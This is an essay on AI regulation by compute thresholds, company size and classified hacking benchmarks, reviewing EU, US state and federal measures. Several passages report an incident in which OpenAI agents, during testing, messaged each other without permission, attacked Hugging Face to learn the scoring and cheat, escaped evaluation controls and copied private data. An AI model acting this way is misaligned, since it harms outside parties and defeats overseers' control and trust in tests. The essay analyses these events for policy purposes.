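*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and that 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They had not been instructed to attack anyone outside the test, and some refused to take part.

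Training compute is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or 1,200. In this case, the number of copies mattered because they could share discoveries and divide the work. OpenAI also found that the agents behind most of the activity did an unusually large amount of reasoning. Many were working on tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and they rarely gave up.

Test conditions also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. Adding the instructions and control software from the commercial version of ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. Those additions involve no training, so the compute total would be the same with or without them. The result also supports both laws' decision to ignore safeguards when classifying a model, because a company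 may switch them off for its own tests.

Counting inference as well as training would not have solved the problem. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) had explained why more than a year earlier. It argues that several people or companies may operate the same agent without knowing about each other, and that an agent may reuse results that took another agent a great deal of computation. Something similar happened in July, when one agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. An inspector who looked only at the second agent's compute would have underestimated the computation behind its actions. The paper proposes regulating agents by how extensively they operate on their own.

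The defence of thresholds as a first filter still applies in part, because a model of this size would probably have qualified for testing, but the agents escaped during testing. A law that uses compute to select models for evaluation also has to ensure that the evaluation is secure.

Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI or from an inquiry whose scope OpenAI helped set. METR's report of the same name (2026) reports that two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI over six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. They had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment, but they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

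### Before release

Some of the behavior began long before the July tests. According to OpenAI, an agent left its first unauthorized message on May 12, while it was still in training, and another reached the internet two weeks later. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would have applied too late, and never to a model the company kept for research.

Executive Order 14110 went furthest in this respect because its reporting duties began with planned training and didn't depend on release. If training the research model took more than 10^26 operations and the order had still been in force, the government would have learned of the model, but it couldn't have used the order to stop the training or the tests.

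The EU AI Act probably doesn't cover OpenAI's research model, although it does cover some unreleased models, because the duty to notify the Commission can begin months before release. The Act exempts models used only for research, but under the guidelines a company loses the exemption if it relies on the model for processes essential to a product. OpenAI might have used the research model to improve its commercial models, but its account of the incident doesn't establish that, and it is unclear whether such use would end the exemption.

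Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites work by Pistillo that reads the Act more broadly, concluding that it applies to AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. But the Act has separate rules for systems and for general-purpose models, so this conclusion alone doesn't bring an internal model under the systemic-risk duties. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how the obligations for internal use should operate while a model is running.

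If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, the research exemption didn't apply to it, and the company had to record and report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private data from Hugging Face to a public location. The European duties could therefore apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind roughly 5 percent of the activity, but not to the model behind most of it.

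Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, but supplying it to a business in the EU would probably still count as placing it on the market.

### The limits of selected cases

These models are well known because they were surprising. Small models that turn out to be harmless and large ones that perform as expected get little attention, so these cases can't show how often a threshold fails. Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely to exceed 10^23 operations and 33 that probably exceeded 10^25, the European threshold. That leaves about 290 in between, including R1. To find out what share of dangerous models the European threshold misses, researchers would have to test a representative sample of models above and below it for dangerous capabilities, and no such survey exists.

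The cases don't show that the European threshold of 10^25 misses dangerous models. Only R1, ESM3 and Evo 2 have well-documented compute totals below it, and researchers haven't shown that any of them gives a non-expert much help in causing serious harm. GPT-5, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's research model were probably above the threshold, so they are evidence only that compute can't rank the leading models by danger.

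Comparisons within one model are more reliable than comparisons between different companies' models, such as R1 and o1, which differ in data, design and training as well as compute. o1 solved more problems when it had more attempts, R1-Zero improved fivefold with little extra training, and OpenAI's commercial software greatly reduced attempts to compromise its systems. In each case, total training compute stayed the same or nearly the same while behavior changed substantially. It is still unknown how often such changes make a harmless model dangerous.

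## Later laws: company size, capability tests and classified benchmarks

Legislators who wrote AI rules after the first American order and the European AI Act knew the objections to compute thresholds. Most of them kept the 10^26-operation threshold anyway and added a test of company size. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, replaced the compute threshold with a classified test of how well a model can hack.

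| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish model reports and a safety framework; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to California's | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
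| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | 10^26 operations | Assess and reduce risks | In force since January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | None; developers may offer early access | Framework finished in August, unpublished as of September |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | 10^26 operations; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Safety framework and audits; licensed assessors for the top tier | In committee, under revision |
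| Great American AI Act (House) | Reportedly $500 million in revenue | Reports and outside audits | Discussion draft |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | A compute threshold | Government testing before release | Introduced |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, outside auditor, board review | Voluntary; first deadline December 31 |

### Compute plus company size

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and also met a cost test. A nine-member board could have changed the compute figure later, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether a law should depend on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks.

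Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 carries out their recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law kept the figure Newsom had questioned but placed much lighter duties on companies above it.

Under SB 53, every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has some duties, such as publishing a report when it releases the model. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which the California State Assembly described as a way to avoid overburdening startups.

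Revenue has little to do with danger, because a model is no safer if its developer earns $400 million instead of $600 million. The better justification for a revenue threshold is that safety frameworks cost money to write and follow, and large companies can afford them. But a company can reach the compute threshold long before the revenue threshold, since the computation for a training run of 10^26 operations may cost only about $70 million.

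New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures as California. South Korea's AI Basic Act also imposes safety duties for models above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 by decree. A shared number lets developers do one calculation for several governments. But it isn't independent evidence that 10^26 is the right threshold, because later lawmakers could have copied it from the American order.

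### The case for regulating developers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in a 2025 proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that would regulate developers rather than models. Their concerns include models that deceive their own developers, operate with unprecedented autonomy, or help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. Systems that might do this cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only five to ten American firms build them. A law could identify those firms by their total spending on AI, without counting the operations used to train each model.

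*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that two models from the same base may differ only by a little fine-tuning and usually behave alike, so testing both may waste effort. It suggests that policymakers may therefore prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models.

Some dangers come from how a company works. A duty on OpenAI to keep its tests secure would have applied to the Hugging Face incident regardless of the models' training compute. A company's total spending on compute is also harder to reduce than the size of one training run. OpenAI probably cut the training compute for GPT-5, but not its total compute spending.

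In its comments on the draft report of Newsom's expert group, LawAI, an institute that studies AI and law, instead preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. It argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and that compute currently meets these criteria best. LawAI conceded that any threshold will become obsolete, so it wanted officials to be able to update the definitions quickly.

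The main weakness of developer-based regulation is that it misses small firms with dangerous models. For example, ten people might spend less than a million dollars retraining an open biological model such as Evo 2 on human viruses and selling access to the result. No size test in the table would cover them, although their model could be more worrying than anything a large company sells.

A compute threshold would probably miss them too, and adding a size test can't help. When a law requires both high compute and high revenue, the second condition can only remove companies from its scope. To cover a larger number of dangerous models, a law would have to apply when *either* condition is met, or add a capability test that works below both thresholds.

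Revenue tests can also take effect too late. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the summer of 2026, would require certain companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, points out that the bill counts only revenue a model has already earned, so every new model starts out exempt, even though its first day is the most dangerous. California's test has a milder form of this problem, since a startup whose sales take off in March doesn't count as large until the following January.

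The gap matters less for now because most companies that train the largest models are rich. It will widen if training a model at today's frontier becomes cheap enough for companies with little revenue.

### Achiam and Shavit on small models

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit disagreed publicly in June 2026 about whether a law needs a compute threshold. Achiam, who left OpenAI that summer, criticized standards based on training FLOP. Shavit defended them, arguing that they protect smaller models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) had already credited him with a version of this argument, that such thresholds spare small companies and academics.

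If a threshold is meant to find dangerous models, the evidence from DeepSeek-R1 and from falling compute requirements favors Achiam. Shavit's argument is about a different purpose, telling most developers that they have nothing to do. Suppose a university group trains a model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 1.8 × 10^22 operations, which is less than a five-thousandth of 10^26, so the group needs to do nothing more. Under a law based only on capability, it might have to test its model for hacking and weapons skills just to learn that it was exempt.

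A compute threshold exempts small models no matter who makes them. A revenue test can't fully replace this protection, because it exempts only small firms. Many universities take in more than $500 million a year, and large technology companies train thousands of small models that nobody worries about.

Shavit's argument is therefore strong for models far below the threshold and weaker for those close to it. Exempting a model at a five-thousandth of the threshold carries little risk today, but exempting one the size of R1, at about 4 percent, is riskier. A lower threshold for a simple notification, with heavier duties only after testing, would reduce that risk and keep most of the protection.

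### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines all of these ideas. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a weather model would be exempt at any size.

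Two higher tiers depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates:

- A *large* frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A *very large* frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. An organization licensed by the government must also assess whether its precautions are adequate.

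The first of these tiers has a low revenue figure, about $17 million a year, so the spending figure mostly determines which companies fall into it. A company with $100 million in annual revenue that has spent $1.5 billion on AI would count as large under the federal bill but not in California. One with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $500 million on AI would count as large only in California.

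Because the bill's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, a laboratory with rich investors and no customers could spend $5 billion and train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defends the financial tests in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as a way to focus on a handful of companies and leave startups alone. But the tests would also exempt this laboratory, which has far more money than the startups he describes.

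The bill describes danger more fully than the 2023 order did. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping someone create or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Together with the generality requirement, this definition covers all three parts of dangerous generality. Safety frameworks must also address whether a company should use a model internally, so the duties apply before release.

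But a company only has to consider these dangers if its model passes the 10^26 compute threshold. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation, but not lower the compute threshold, and requires a review every two years. The official must consider algorithmic efficiency, even though better efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold. Covering a dangerous model below 10^26 would require a new act of Congress.

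Under the bill's text as introduced in July, officials could move the thresholds only to exempt more models, which at least protects small developers from a regulator who wants to expand coverage. thezvi reports that the first analysis he saw of the bill objected that officials could move the thresholds and so threaten open models. He himself is concerned that the bill would permanently displace state laws while leaving enforcement to one federal official, who might not be interested. If the official wasn't, nobody could fall back on California's or New York's rules.

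LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no House action after the bill went to two committees on the day it was introduced. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would displace only less strict state laws and would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Recursive self-improvement is closer to the usual fears about AGI than anything in the 2023 order. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

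The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June as a draft for comment. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, describes a 269-page draft that would require outside audits of frontier developers and override some state laws. The website corsummit (2026) gives the draft's revenue threshold as $500 million, but a secondary source like this is weak evidence of the draft's contents.

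Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter use of compute. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would force developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Advocates of compute as a first filter similarly recommend using a threshold to select models for testing, but under this bill the government would run the tests.

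### A classified test of hacking

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order has no compute threshold or company-size test.

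The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The final order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory license for new models.

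The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful to the people who have to fix them. The category therefore helps officials decide whose networks should get a powerful tool early, as well as which models to examine.

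The NSA needs a model to test, so designation comes later than a compute count would. The agency also relies on developers to come forward, whereas the 2023 order required them to report. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

However, the government has shown that it can act without the developer's consent. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hendrix (2026), in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, reports that the directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. The government acted before the order's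 classified benchmark was due on August 1. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model for review has to consider that the review could lead to a compulsory restriction.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework. It would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it had not disclosed the testing metrics or a start date. thezvi reports that the White House had circulated a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

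### Secret tests and public thresholds

One reason to keep test questions secret is that developers can train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it more capable. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds such tests, makes this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Realistic questions in a hacking test could also reveal attack methods or unfixed flaws. A developer that knew the exact passing score could make its model perform just below it.

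But secrecy removes the main advantage of a rule, which is that people know in advance whom it binds. A developer can't tell whether its model will qualify until the government tells it. Investors and foreign governments can't tell at all, and neither can a rival that suspects the NSA of favoring one company over another. If the NSA raised the threshold so that fewer models qualified, the public might never learn of it.

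The number of attempts in a test also matters. Suppose a model qualifies if it completes a simulated attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time in the long run would qualify in about 32 percent of tests, and one that succeeds 40 percent of the time would fail to qualify in about 17 percent. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30 successes, both error rates fall below 2 percent. Outsiders who don't know how many attempts the NSA allows can't judge whether a designation is reliable.

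The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". That faith is harder to justify when the institutions are weak. The civilian agency that tests AI models for the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the center more influence and money, but critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings.

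The government could keep the questions secret and publish almost everything else. Scale AI and CAISSI did roughly this with DualChem, a test of chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. They withheld the test data but disclosed the number of questions (600), the number of models tested (about 30) and the best models' score (about 67 percent). The NSA could publish the kinds of tasks it uses, the number of attempts and how many models have qualified. The British AI Security Institute already publishes results from its own hacking simulations.

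A public compute threshold could also determine which models go to the classified test. Developers would know in advance whether they had to take part, and nobody would have to reveal the test questions. The order has no such public screening metric, so a developer that thinks its model is harmless has no clear signal that it should ask.

### What a hacking test leaves out

A hacking test measures performance at one harmful task more directly than compute can. But the new category leaves out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2023 order's definition also mentioned. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not qualify if it was poor at attacking computers. DualChem addresses part of this gap, but a high score on it doesn't make a model a covered frontier model.

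The test doesn't consider breadth of ability either. The order refers to "AI models" in general, so a narrow program that only found and exploited software flaws could qualify, while a model that matched skilled people at law, medicine and engineering but was mediocre at hacking would not. An AGI would presumably qualify, but only because hacking is one of the cognitive tasks it could do. This suggests that the 2026 category is a response to a specific risk rather than a stand-in for AGI. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from concern about whether AI systems follow human values to concern about security.

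A long simulated attack tests only part of a model's ability to act without human control. It shows whether the model can plan and complete dozens of steps without help. But because the tester orders the attack, the test doesn't show whether the model would attack a network without orders, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. To measure that behavior, a tester would have to give the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to break the rules, and see what it did.

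Federal agencies have dealt with this danger separately. In October 2026 the NSA and two civilian agencies issued ten practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance covers training and evaluation, the stages in which the July agents escaped. It recommends, among other things, that developers confirm they have contained an incident before letting agents resume work. The guidance could help a careful company, but it is voluntary.

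### "Super intelligence" as a legal term

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people at practically everything, which is a higher standard than AGI. The title could suggest that the accord is the first official document to regulate such systems by name.

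Trump's Executive Order 14434, signed the same day, gives the term a much wider meaning. It tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This definition would cover an email filter that predicts whether a message is spam. The order contains no test of breadth, performance or autonomy, and it changes no existing statute.

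The accord itself applies to SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic because they signed it. They met administration officials on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed to do. By the end of December they are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. Those controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

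None of these commitments depends on a model's capabilities or training compute. The accord is the simplest form of developer-based regulation, with no threshold or penalty. This avoids disputes about how to count operations, but a seventh company with an equally dangerous model has no obligations under the accord until it chooses to sign.

Executive Order 14434 could still lead to a legal test. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence. As IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) points out, Congress would have to adopt the proposal. If the new definition were as broad as the old one, it would cover both spam filters and frontier models. If it required superhuman ability, officials would have to measure that ability and would face the same choice between a numerical threshold, a public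 test and a secret test.
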